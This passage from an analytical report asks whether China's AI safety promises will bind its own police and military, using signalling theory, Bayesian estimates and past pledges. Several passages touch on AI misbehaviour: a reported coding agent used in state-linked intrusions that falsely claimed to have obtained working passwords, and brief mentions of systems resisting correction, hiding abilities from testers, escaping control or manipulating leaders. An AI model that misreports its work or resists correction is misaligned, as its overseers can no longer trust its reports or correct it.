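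It also matters whether officials have humanity's survival in mind or the nation's. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique of an influential American essay on superintelligence, borrows the idea from Sears (2023) that appealing to humanity's survival encourages mutual restraint, while appealing to the nation's tends to make a shared danger worse. "Human control" sounds like an appeal to humanity. It would be one in practice if Beijing accepted restraint on its own programmes as well as asking Washington to coordinate.

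### The self-binding test

The best single test of whether a state is safety-oriented or securitising is whether it makes rules that restrict its own police or army. A securitising state has much less reason to make such rules, since police and military uses of AI are the ones it means to protect. Rules for companies cannot separate the two kinds of state, because a securitising state also wants to know what private models can do, keep the best ones from its rivals and stop chatbots from spreading criticism.

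A safety rule is evidence against securitisation only if it binds an agency with security functions. If a health ministry has to abandon a diagnostic system, the state has given up a capability for the sake of safety, but it may still exempt its police.

Whether a rule counts as safety-oriented also depends on the reason for it. Suppose the Party leadership forbids the army to use a certain model because it fears a foreign back door or doubts the loyalty of the officers who would run it. The army loses a tool it wanted, but the rule is not about safety in the relevant sense. It would be if the leadership acted because the operators could not correct the system, or because the system injured people it was used on.

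Some analysts would give priority to that last kind of harm. In Open Forum's *‘AI safety’ also means protection from authoritarian abuse*, Allen, Attrill and Ryan of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute argue that AI safety should include protection from governments. They describe how China uses AI in policing, in drafting indictments and in monitoring prisoners' facial expressions on camera. On their view, a surveillance system can be a safety failure even if it works perfectly. That seems right ethically, but a forecaster should record the two kinds of limit separately, because a state could well forbid its police to use a system that nobody can correct while letting them keep a reliable one that tracks dissidents.

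Secrecy is a serious problem for the test because it can hide both rules and violations of them. Armies keep many of their rules secret, and one that banned systems that resist correction would have good reason to hide the ban, since an enemy could learn from it what the army's weapons cannot do. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme. A published rule should therefore count as a pass only if there is some sign that an agency changed what it was doing.

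Another objection is that few states restrict their militaries' use of AI. The European Union's AI Act excludes systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes. If almost every state fails, a fail is weak evidence about any one of them, and it would be unfair to treat it as peculiar to China. This objection is largely correct, so a forecaster should update much more on a pass than on a fail. A pass is still possible. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before any treaty banned such programmes. Police forces are also easier to restrict than armies, and the AI Act forbids police to use live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions. An early pass in China would therefore probably come from limits on the police.

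The United States gets a mixed result on the same test. Its leaders securitise AI openly. Vice President Vance warned in Paris in 2025 of "hostile foreign adversaries" weaponising it, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials who equate AI leadership with national security create an almost irresistible case against regulation. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found both threat and risk language in 25 American texts, with risk language dominant in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In March 2024 the White House budget office told federal agencies to stop using AI that affected people's rights or safety unless it met minimum safeguards, and the Trump administration's replacement of April 2025 kept a similar duty for "high-impact" uses. These rules bind the government itself, including federal police work, but they allow waivers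 and exempt national security systems. A separate framework of October 2024 forbade the military and intelligence agencies some uses, including removing people from decisions to launch nuclear weapons, but it is hard to show that any agency wanted to do that. American civilian agencies therefore pass in part, while the military and the intelligence services mostly do not. Democracy does not guarantee a better result in future. Madzarevic compared the US Patriot Act with China's Great Firewall and found that a long emergency can make a democracy's policymaking resemble an authoritarian state's.

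### Hard cases

Policies often have several purposes. A regulator might test every chatbot before release, both for forbidden political answers and for knowledge that would help somebody build a biological weapon. China already has part of such a system, because companies file security assessments with the CAC. Chinese legal scholars and companies have proposed registration or licensing for models above some threshold of capability or computing power, according to *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025). Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, traces China's rules on generative AI partly to fears for ideology and regime security.

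The political half of the imagined test protects the regime. A securitising state would also want the weapons half, which looks like pure safety work, because a terrorist with a pathogen threatens the Party as much as anyone. The two kinds of state are easier to tell apart when a model gives impeccable political answers but is also good at weapons design. If the regulator holds that model back and a Chinese company loses money, the state has accepted a commercial loss for the sake of safety. The rule still doesn't bind the state itself unless the version built for the police or the army also has to pass the test.

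A ban on releasing model weights is similarly ambiguous. A government might impose one to prevent misuse or to keep a valuable model from its rivals. The scope of the ban should show which reason dominates. A ban for safety would cover a small model that is good at designing pathogens but not a large, harmless one. A ban for national advantage would do roughly the reverse, and would probably let the state's own laboratories keep using the restricted models. Either ban would mainly restrict companies, but it would also bind the state if, for instance, it stopped a ministry from giving a powerful model to a friendly government.

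A secret state programme with strict internal safeguards is harder to classify. A military laboratory might stop training whenever a system resists correction, and might already have abandoned a promising system for that reason. It would have given up something useful for safety, which counts even though the programme is secret. Whether the laboratory is exempt from limits depends on who can waive the safeguards. If its director can set them aside when a deadline approaches, the programme is in effect exempt. If somebody outside the laboratory has to agree, and sometimes refuses, the state has placed real limits on its own programme. The forecaster may not learn any of this for years, so the programme can meet the definition of safety orientation and still be no help in making a forecast.

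An emergency power to shut down AI models can serve either securitisation or safety. Switching off a company's product overnight fits the phrase "urgent and exceptional measures" in Buzan and Wæver's later definition of securitisation, quoted in Stritzel (2007). But a careful government would also want that power if an AI agent began copying itself across servers. The details of the law would matter more than its title. A power that officials can use only when a system causes or threatens physical or technical harm is a safety measure. If they can also use it when a chatbot "disturbs public order", they can silence a model during a protest. And if the police ministry's systems are exempt, the law leaves out some of the systems whose failure could do the most damage.

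Such a power also needs an end date, or at least a review by someone who does not hold it. Egypt's emergency law was in place almost continuously from 1967 to 2011.

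## When an official statement is evidence of future policy

An official statement is evidence of future policy to the extent that a sincere government is more likely to make it than an insincere one. A safety-oriented state and a securitising state would both say that AI must stay under human control, so that statement alone does little to distinguish them. Economists and political scientists have studied when listeners should still believe such statements and which actions deserve more weight.

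### When cheap talk is informative

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make or go back on without penalty. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain it with a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability when the employer doesn't. If Sally would be bored in too easy a job and overwhelmed in too hard a one, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can simply ask her. But if the hard job pays better and the employer cannot easily monitor her work, Sally will claim high ability whatever the truth, and the employer will learn nothing from her answer.

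Most diplomacy falls between these cases, because governments' interests partly overlap. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a speaker who has private information and a listener who acts on what the speaker says. In their model, the speaker reports only the range in which the truth lies, and the speaker's reports become more informative as the two sides' interests get closer.

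A simple version of the model shows why. Let t, a number between 0 and 1, stand for how strictly Beijing will limit its own use of AI. Foreign governments don't know t and think every value equally likely. Beijing would like them to believe t + b, which is somewhat more than the truth. It can send two messages, "some limits" and "strict limits", and it switches from one to the other at a cutoff c. Listeners who hear "some limits" will guess c/2, the middle of the lower range, and those who hear "strict limits" will guess (1 + c)/2. A government exactly at the cutoff must find the two messages equally good, so the belief it wants, c + b, has to lie halfway between the two guesses:

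c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], which gives c = ½ − 2b

If b is 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3. Governments below the cutoff say "some limits", and a listener who hears "strict limits" can reasonably guess 0.65. When b reaches 0.25, the cutoff falls to zero, and listeners learn nothing from the statement because every government says "strict limits".

The theory therefore predicts vague language between governments that trust each other a little, and "human control" is an example. Farrell and Rabin find it absurd to ignore such language when the speaker has no motive to lie, though they concede that treating cheap talk as noise is always consistent with rationality. They write that people usually start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" In Beijing's case, a reputation for responsibility could weaken the argument for American chip controls and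 attract members to the AI organisation it promotes, and a government would want those things even if it planned to exempt its army.

### Making a promise expensive

A costly signal is an act that a state would not find worthwhile unless it had the intention the act suggests. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds. Leaders tie their hands when they make a commitment that will hurt them only if they break it, for example by angering their own public. They sink costs when they use up resources immediately, whatever happens later, for example by mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this also brings a greater risk of war. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilisation both sinks costs and ties hands, because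 troops who are already in position also make victory more likely. Bluffing becomes possible in a model that includes both effects.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two further kinds of cost. A state incurs instalment costs in future regardless of what it does, as with the upkeep of a foreign base. It incurs reducible costs at the start but can recover some of them by keeping its word. In Quek's experiments, low-cost versions of most signals were no more credible than costless statements, but reducible costs added credibility even when they were low. The experiments measured what observers believed, not whether the senders were honest, but they suggest that a token gesture shouldn't count for much.

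CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the four kinds of cost to AI. It counts public policy statements and votes in international bodies as tying hands, and licensing rules and large test facilities as sunk costs. It treats sustained verification as an instalment cost and investment in interpretable models as a reducible cost. The list slightly overstates how informative these acts are, because a costly act can fail to separate the two kinds of state. For example, a securitising state might build the same test facility to find out which models its army can use.

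Much of the theory is about threats, whereas a promise of human control is meant to reassure. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. It concludes that sunk costs work badly for this, because a state that secretly plans aggression gains more from being trusted than an honest one does, and so will accept the same losses and wait. Penalties that a state suffers only if it breaks its promise are more useful, but they have to be larger than what it would gain by breaking it. The same reasoning applies to Beijing's promises of human control.

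| Act | Ties hands? | Sinks costs? | Would a securitising state do it too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A speech on human control | Slightly, since foreigners can quote it later | No | Almost certainly |
| A signed commitment | Yes, if it names a duty that somebody can check | Only the effort of negotiating | Often, if the terms are vague or exempt the army |
| A budget for safety testing | Hardly | Yes, with running costs to follow | Quite possibly |
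| A right for outsiders to inspect police or military AI | Yes, because inspectors can expose a breach | Yes, because the state gives up secrets | Rarely |

A speech constrains a leader only if somebody will punish the leader for going back on it. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the country gained from it. Chinese leaders are even less likely to face that sort of punishment, because they face no competitive elections and the press cannot campaign against them. Other governments can complain, but they already complain about so much that another complaint would probably add little pressure.

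Martin (2010) explains in *International Institutions* that signing an agreement can bind a state or signal what it intends. China's ratification of the World AI Cooperation Organization's founding agreement does little of either. Beijing promoted the organisation and gains influence from it, so it had reason to join regardless of its plans for its own police. Ratifying an agreement that obliged each member to report accidents with government AI systems would be more informative.

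The state can't recover money it has spent on safety testing, whatever policy it later chooses, so the spending doesn't affect that choice. The spending can still be useful evidence of future policy if the testers have some power over security agencies.

An inspection right is the strongest signal of the four because a government whose police ignore the rules risks public exposure by granting it, whereas it would lose only some secrecy if they complied. The Soviet Union resisted inspections on its territory for decades, so its acceptance of American inspectors at its missile facilities under a 1987 treaty was far better evidence of a change in policy than another speech about peace would have been. AI is harder to inspect than missiles. Patell and Guest note that inspectors would have to establish both that the known systems lack a dangerous capability or tendency and that no secret systems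 exist. They also warn that anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo its training to refuse certain requests.

Even a sincere promise may not last, and Patell and Guest give two reasons. The first, which they call the "type shift" problem, is that the people in charge can be replaced or change their minds. The second, the "power shift" problem, is that a state that gains a great deal of power from AI has more to gain from breaking its word and less to fear from the people it made the promise to. Even if a Chinese leader honestly intended in 2026 to keep commanders in charge of military AI, that would be weak evidence of policy in 2035.

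### How far one statement should move a forecast

Bayes' rule puts these judgements into numbers. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 30% probability that safety rules will come to bind the Chinese state's own agencies. Call p the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if that is true, and q the probability of seeing it if it is false. Then:

new probability = (0.30 × p) ÷ (0.30 × p + 0.70 × q)

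The likelihood ratio, p ÷ q, is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the rival hypothesis. The figures below are illustrative. They compare a speech that again calls for human control with a concession, such as letting outside experts inspect an AI system that the police use.

| Evidence | p | q | Likelihood ratio | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
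| The speech | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.12 | 32% |
| The costly act | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 | 72% |
| No costly act | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 24% |
| No speech, where one was expected | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 12.5% |

The speech barely changes the forecast because nearly any Chinese government would give it. The act that requires the government to give something up changes the forecast a lot, even though a sincere government would perform it less than a third of the time. Its absence is only weak evidence of insincerity, since most sincere governments wouldn't have performed it either.

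If Xi discussed AI with a foreign president without mentioning human control, the forecast should fall by much more than it rises when he includes the usual sentence about it. Forecasters should therefore watch for officials dropping or qualifying the phrase.

Repeated statements add very little evidence. Once the wording has become standard, officials will repeat it under either hypothesis, so each repetition has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A forecaster who knew of the earlier statements has also already counted them in the starting probability of 30%. Treating the six main statements since 2018 as independent pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 1.12, would wrongly raise that probability to about 46%.

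The most important number here is the 0.05 probability that a securitising state would make the concession. If that probability were 0.15, perhaps because the state wanted chip controls lifted, the concession would raise the forecast to 46% instead of 72%. People often disagree about what a Chinese concession means because they disagree about how readily an insincere government would make it.

### Foreign and domestic audiences

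A speaker's incentive to mislead depends on who is listening. Chinese leaders may gain if a foreign government overestimates their restraint, but they usually lose if their own officials misunderstand them. For example, a provincial governor who wrongly thinks Beijing now puts AI safety ahead of growth will hold up projects the leaders wanted. By Crawford and Sobel's logic, instructions to officials should therefore be more informative than assurances to foreigners, even though both are cheap talk. This is a reason to give Xi's remarks to the Politburo in 2025 more weight than his remarks to Trump in 2026.

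The distinction between assurances to foreigners and instructions to officials isn't always clear. Foreign analysts read Chinese domestic texts, and the people who write those texts know it. Chinese leaders also use domestic statements to reassure the public, and they often ask officials for growth and safety in the same document without saying which takes priority. An assurance to foreigners becomes more credible when the leadership repeats it at home as an instruction and names an agency to carry it out.

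### The Policy Change Index

If leaders need their officials to understand them, domestic propaganda should help predict policy. In *Reading China*, Chan and Zhong (2018) tested this with the People's Daily, the Communist Party's official newspaper. Party leaders set subjects for its editorials and check the drafts, and the general secretary must approve the most important ones. Chan and Zhong collected 1,910,989 articles, almost everything the paper published between May 1946 and March 2019. About 11.8% appeared on the front page.

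Their Policy Change Index imitates a reader who has followed the paper so closely that he can guess which stories will make the front page. If his guesses suddenly get worse, the editors' priorities have probably changed. Chan and Zhong trained software on five years of articles at a time to guess from an article's text, length and day of publication whether it had been on the front page. They then tested the software on articles they had held back from those five years, and on the articles of the following quarter. The index is the difference between the two scores, ignoring the sign:

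PCI = |F1(past five years) − F1(new quarter)|

F1 combines the share of the software's front-page guesses that were right with the share of real front-page articles it found. Plain accuracy would be misleading, because software that always guessed "not on the front page" would be right 88% of the time.

A large difference suggests that policy will change but doesn't show how. To find out, Chan and Zhong read samples of the articles that the software had misjudged. In early 1993 the software did better on the new quarter than on the previous five years. The leadership had been split over market reform, but the front page was now more consistent. The articles pointed to reform of state-owned companies and support for private ones, and in November the government began a broad programme of that kind.

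The index also rose before the Great Leap Forward of 1958, the economic reforms of 1978 and the slowdown in market reform of the mid-2000s. Chan and Zhong report no major false alarms. The index did not predict the Cultural Revolution of 1966, which Mao began as a covert operation against his opponents, or the four-trillion-yuan stimulus of 2008, which responded to a sudden crisis abroad. It did not register the suppression of the Tiananmen protests in 1989 at all. On 4 June that year, the newspaper printed only one article on the subject, just over a hundred characters long.

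This is a good record, but Chan and Zhong compiled it after the events. They settled on five-year periods after trying other lengths. The software's language data also came from articles published up to 2017, so its analysis of the papers of the 1950s used some information about how the language would later change. Four successes are too few to support a reliable hit rate.

Forecasts made in advance are better evidence. In March 2019 Chan and Zhong predicted that China would not soon give in to American demands for changes to its economic system. The Mercatus Center's *How the Policy Change Index Can Help Us Understand China's Next Moves* notes that the People's Daily was not preparing its readers for concessions, and that the trade talks broke down two weeks after the index had pointed to that outcome. The brief also claims a success for 2020, when military coverage rose and Chinese fighter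 jets crossed the median line of the Taiwan Strait a few months later. That is less convincing, because the prediction of "some form of military aggression" was vague and the brief promotes the centre's own tool.

The same newspaper may also contain warnings of repression. In *The "Value" of Propaganda*, Chan and Zhong (2020) used it to build another index, which estimates the probability of political crackdowns. *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026) instead compares policy documents directly, using software to sort 3,675 pairs of central-government texts on AI by how policy changed between them, such as expanding, becoming more restrictive or reversing.

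For AI, the index is a reason to look for departures from the usual pattern. One more article on "safe and controllable" AI is weak evidence of future policy. The evidence would be stronger if front-page articles began to warn officials that safety may slow growth, or that the police must give up some systems, because the Party would then be preparing people for a loss.

The failure to predict the Cultural Revolution and the Tiananmen suppression is a serious limitation here. Both were struggles over power that the leaders had reasons to hide. Rules for the police and the army are more like those events than like economic reform, which needs millions of people to change what they do. The People's Daily could therefore give useful warning of a new law for AI companies but none of a new rule for military laboratories.

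### What happened to earlier pledges

Another way to judge China's present promises is to look at its past ones. At a press conference with President Obama in Washington on 25 September 2015, Xi made two statements about what China's security forces would not do. China also promised during the visit to restrict its ivory trade.

| Pledge | Before | After | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No state theft of trade secrets for commercial gain | More than 70 intrusions in April 2014, falling from mid-2014 | Fewer than five in May 2016; new American charges in December 2018 | Kept for a time, then broken, according to Washington |
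| No intention to militarise the Spratly Islands | Runways under construction on artificial islands | Anti-aircraft guns by the end of 2016, missiles by 2018 | Broken |
| Nearly complete bans on ivory trade | Legal workshops and shops | Legal commercial trade ended in December 2017 | Largely kept |

The cyber pledge is the closest parallel to an AI rule that would bind the Chinese state itself, because it limited what China's military and intelligence hackers could do. According to the text published by China Daily (2015), both governments promised not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to help their companies compete. The pledge still allowed ordinary spying for national security.

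Intrusions by 72 groups that the security company FireEye suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that China appeared to be keeping its word. But FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) shows that the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. Thirteen of the groups also continued to break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after September 2015. FireEye could see only part of the activity, mostly on its customers' networks, so some of the decline may be due to hackers hiding better.

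There are several explanations for the fall. In May 2014 the United States charged five PLA officers with commercial espionage, and a week before Xi's visit Obama said that Washington was preparing measures that would significantly strain relations. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reported that some in the Obama administration credited this kind of pressure with the fall. An article in Lawfare argued instead that American exposure of the hackers had helped Xi, who was centralising the armed forces and wanted to stop officers from using state resources for private gain. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two men with hacking companies for China's Ministry of State Security, and American officials accused Beijing of violating the 2015 commitment.

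Whether or not the pledge caused the fall, it did little to help forecasters predict the fall, because anyone watching the intrusions could already see them declining.

The Spratly statement was a worse guide to later policy. The White House's *The President’s News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015) records Xi saying that "China does not intend to pursue militarization" of the islands. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit* records that the United States was already worried about military and civilian construction on the disputed reefs. By the end of 2016 satellite images showed anti-aircraft guns on all seven of China's artificial islands there, and in 2018 American media reported that China had put missiles on three of them. Chinese officials replied that defensive equipment was not militarisation. They could dispute that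 Xi had broken a promise because he had described an intention and had not defined "militarization". Officials could make a similar argument about "human control".

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) includes the cyber and ivory pledges but not Xi's sentence on militarisation. The omission could be innocent, since the list covered joint outcomes and Xi was speaking only for China. Still, the list contained no order for Chinese officers to stop building.

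China promised to ban nearly all ivory imports and exports and to take timely steps to end domestic commercial trade. It shut its licensed workshops and shops by the end of 2017, although illegal sales continued. China had promised specific actions, outsiders could check them by visiting the shops, and the losses fell on a small industry. To keep the Spratly promise, the armed forces would have had to give up valuable bases, and the two sides had not agreed on what would count as a breach. A promise to keep AI under human control is currently more like the Spratly promise.

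Three pledges are too few to estimate how often China keeps its promises, particularly when each illustrates a different result. Lists of Chinese promises usually have selection bias, because the compiler knows how each case ended. Critics of Beijing cite the islands, and Chinese diplomats cite the successes. Governments add another bias by promising what they already plan to do. For example, a Chinese official had said in May 2015, four months before Xi's visit, that the country would eventually end its ivory trade.

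A fairer test would take a document written before the results were known, such as the ministry's outcome list, and score every item in it as of a fixed date. Some of the list's dozens of items were easy, such as adopting an International Monetary Fund standard for economic data, which China did within weeks, and joining an American-led naval exercise in 2016. Others failed, including the investment treaty that both governments called a top economic priority but never concluded. Very few items required Chinese security agencies to give anything up, so even a high overall score would be weak evidence about limits on police or military AI. Unilateral statements like the one on the Spratlys need a separate list, since a sample of joint documents would miss them.

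### Cover for officials and scientists

Official statements influence other people as well as giving clues to what leaders intend. In February 1977 the People's Daily told its readers to uphold whatever Mao had decided. On 12 May 1978, after Deng Xiaoping and his allies had gained influence, the paper printed "Practice is the Sole Criterion for Testing Truth", which implied that Mao could have been wrong. The article contained no orders, but it made criticism of the planned economy much safer, and the reforms began at the end of that year. Chan and Zhong treat the article as an early sign of the reforms, but it probably also helped cause them.

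Talk about human control could work the same way. An engineer who wants a national standard to include tests for models that resist correction can quote the president, and so can a scientist who needs permission to attend a foreign workshop on loss of control. Diplomatic talk can also lead to stronger commitments. Patell and Guest class private assurances as cheap talk, but they argue that regular diplomacy builds the relationships and channels that governments can later use to negotiate such commitments.

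Speeches that help to cause safety rules will more often come before them, which is a good reason to put the likelihood ratio of a speech somewhat above 1.12. The effect on the forecast is still small. If a securitising state would give the speech 75% of the time instead of 85%, the speech would move the forecast from 30% to 35%.

People with other aims can also use official safety statements as political cover. For example, a police ministry could quote Xi on human control to demand access to private companies' models.

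## What China gains from national security uses of AI, and what restrains it

The more China's police, censors and intelligence services gain from AI, the more Beijing would give up by limiting the state's own use of it. Most of the evidence about those gains comes from the agencies themselves and their suppliers, and both have reasons to exaggerate.

### Policing and the courts

Many Chinese cities run a "city brain", a platform that combines cameras, sensors and government databases. In 2020 the police ministry's newspaper reported that Hangzhou's platform had matched a man in the street with a known fugitive, and that officers arrested him within 17 minutes. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes more recent additions. In February 2025 Hangzhou announced that it had connected its city brain to the language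 model DeepSeek-R1, and many police bureaus made similar announcements that year. Police in Weiyuan county, Gansu province, say their system analyses suspects' movements and vehicles to help decide where to send officers. A tender for part of Shanghai's Pudong district called for software that monitors crowds in real time and raises an alarm, but did not specify which kinds of crowd it meant.

Anhui province reports that an AI system cut the time prosecutors need to review a case by 50–70%. In Shanghai, a model recommends whether to charge a suspect and whether to seek a prison term. A prosecutor who wants to be more lenient than the model has to explain why and send an approval form to a senior official. This gives the leadership a check on its own staff, which matters because local officials often ignore Beijing. The check limits prosecutors' discretion without restricting their agency's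 use of AI.

None of this shows how many more crimes the police solve or protests they prevent because of AI. In early 2025 a police bureau could please its superiors just by announcing that it used DeepSeek. Ryan and colleagues judge that generative AI is still at an early stage in city surveillance. China would probably give up less by limiting police AI today than in a few years, when bureaus will have reorganised their work around it.

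### Censorship and opinion management

A national standard now sets out the Party's content rules for chatbots. A model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse, such as those that incite subversion, but fewer than 5% of harmless questions about subjects like history and culture. The second limit helps keep chatbots marketable, because few people would pay for one that avoided Chinese history altogether. Developers must also drop any source of training data if more than 5% of its material is illegal or undesirable.

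To see how such rules affect models, Ryan and colleagues showed four Chinese and two American models about 200 images, most of them on subjects such as the Tiananmen protests. The Chinese models refused more often or left out the sensitive details. Some refused even when they ran on American servers, so part of the censorship is in the models themselves. OpenAI's model also held back on some images, while Google's was the most open.

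Much of the saving goes to the state, because the law makes companies pay for censorship. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance also sell moderation software to smaller firms. The software deletes most banned material within seconds, but companies still advertise for human reviewers, who are better at recognising satire and coded speech. There is too little commercial demand for good models in Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages, so the state pays for models that can monitor what people write and say in those languages.

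Some censorship work also helps safety, because the methods that train a model to refuse questions about Tiananmen can also train it to refuse questions about making pathogens. But these methods don't show whether a model is hiding its abilities from testers, and censors have little reason to investigate that.

### Cyber operations

In November 2025 the American company Anthropic reported that hackers had used its coding agent against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic believed with high confidence that the hackers worked for the Chinese state. The agent did 80–90% of the work, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. Beijing denies sponsoring hackers, and the attribution rests largely on Anthropic's word.

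If the report is right, an intelligence service can now run many operations with few skilled people. Since 2021, Chinese law has required companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of discovering them, so the state learns early about flaws that its hackers could use in such operations.

The case also shows two reasons for caution. The agent sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and an agent that misreports its results could break into a system its operators never meant to touch. The hackers also depended on a foreign company that could watch them and close their accounts, so an intelligence service would much rather run a Chinese model on chips that no foreigner can cut off.

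### Self-reliance under American chip controls

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022, though not consistently. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Chinese companies were also renting American chips in data centres abroad.

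A rule that took effect on 19 November, the day Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, restricts this renting. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to BIS (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the details. An H200 rates about 15,800 units, so the limit is around 760 chips, a small cluster by frontier standards. Linked data centres count as one. Those already over the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

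Chinese companies were short of computing power before the new rule. In November Tencent said its next model would be late, and Alibaba said its cloud business would grow more slowly until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). An analyst it quotes blames American controls. The new rule was only days old, so most of the delay must have come from earlier shortages.

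Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates how far American computing power could exceed China's. If Washington lets Chinese firms rent chips through American cloud companies, the United States has seven times China's computing power at the gap's peak in 2027 and three to five times in 2030. If Washington enforces strict controls, the ratio reaches twelve in 2027. By 2030 it is seventeen if China's chip industry does badly and five if it does well. Domestic chips therefore matter most to Beijing under strict controls, which it has most reason to fear. This helps explain why it pays for them even while American chips are better.

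The money also ties companies to the state. One development zone in Beijing refunds 40% of a firm's computing costs if it uses Chinese chips and 30% if it uses foreign ones. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, describes a feedback loop involving such subsidies. American controls make foreign chips scarce, so firms rebuild their engineering around subsidised Chinese ones. They then depend on the state and try harder to please it, partly by copying the abilities of American models, which leads to calls in Washington for still tighter controls.

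The loop probably exists, but a ten-point difference in subsidy is a small part of it. Firms that need the state's permission to operate would try to please it even if foreign chips were plentiful. Sun also concedes that the loop breaks if Chinese chips become too weak to train competitive models, but argued in May that they had not. Tencent's delay is weak evidence that they could.

Chip shortages make safety limits harder for Beijing to accept. Safety tests use chips that could otherwise train the next model, and a pause looks more dangerous when a rival has several times the computing power. Export controls on chips also support the view that AI is a matter of national survival, which officials can use to justify exempting their own security agencies from those limits.

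### Growth and foreign trust

China's leaders need private companies to invest, and earlier crackdowns frightened investors. Venture capital for Chinese AI startups fell by almost half in the first quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier, according to the Carnegie Endowment, despite the excitement over DeepSeek. The government has begun to assess how new regulations would affect business sentiment. This pressure usually leads regulators to write lighter rules for companies, but few Chinese suppliers will object to police bureaus buying more AI, because the bureaus are their customers.

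China's AI exports depend on foreign trust. The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* (2024) warned that censorship could stop China from selling AI to liberal democracies. Many people in those countries have since adopted Chinese open-weight models, because they can run a copy on their own servers and retrain it. Trust matters more for cloud services, because customers send their data to the supplier.

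Trust matters even less for surveillance equipment, because a government that buys cameras to watch its opposition won't mind that Chinese police use the same ones. China is the world's largest exporter of surveillance equipment, according to Ryan and colleagues. Ryan warned about the export of such tools in Inter Press Service's *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026).

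Growth and exports give Beijing little reason to restrict its police or intelligence services, but it might restrict them out of fear of losing control of the AI systems they use.

### Should an authoritarian state fear loss of control most?

Some people expect the Party to be careful with AI precisely because it is authoritarian. The historian Yuval Noah Harari made a related argument in his book *Nexus* (2024), where he pointed out that an AI system could take over a dictatorship by manipulating a single person. Spelled out, the argument has six premises:

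1. The Party stays in power because soldiers, police and officials obey it.
2. As these people hand decisions to AI systems, the Party comes to depend on the systems' obedience too.
3. A capable enough system could act against the leaders' wishes, and nobody could stop or correct it.
4. Leaders who lost power this way would lose more than elected leaders, who expect to leave office one day and can usually do so safely.
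5. The leaders will hear about warning signs in time.
6. They will then give up the system, even if it is useful.

If all of these are true, authoritarian leaders should limit AI in their own agencies earlier and more strictly than democratic leaders do.

The Party depends on obedience, and AI can make that obedience more secure. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, whereas an automated system might have carried out the order. Leaders who worry about disloyal generals therefore have a reason to want more automation, unless they trust the machines even less.

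Most systems the police use today, such as cameras that count people in a square, could not act against the leadership. The danger comes from agents that plan and act for long periods without supervision, like the one in Anthropic's report, and from systems that control weapons.

If an AI system escaped everyone's control, elected leaders and their voters would be no more able to regain it than authoritarian leaders. Authoritarian leaders have more to fear than elected ones from smaller failures, such as a system that leaks their secrets or secretly favours one faction. Those failures could well worry Xi more than a total loss of control.

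The most doubtful premise is that leaders will hear bad news in time. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an online system that let hospitals report unusual infections directly to Beijing. In December 2019, officials in Wuhan kept early COVID-19 cases out of it. The early warning systems for AI that Xi called for in 2025 would also depend on local officials to report their own failures.

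Police AI has already had this problem. In Xinjiang, the authorities used software called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to pick out Uyghurs for investigation and arrest. Early versions wrongly classified some people as high-risk, and Ryan and colleagues report that superiors ordered officers to follow the software without question. In Shanghai, prosecutors don't tell defence lawyers how accurate their case-handling system is, so the lawyers, who have the most reason to look for its errors, cannot find them. The approval form for lenient prosecutors has a similar effect, because agreeing with the system is less trouble.

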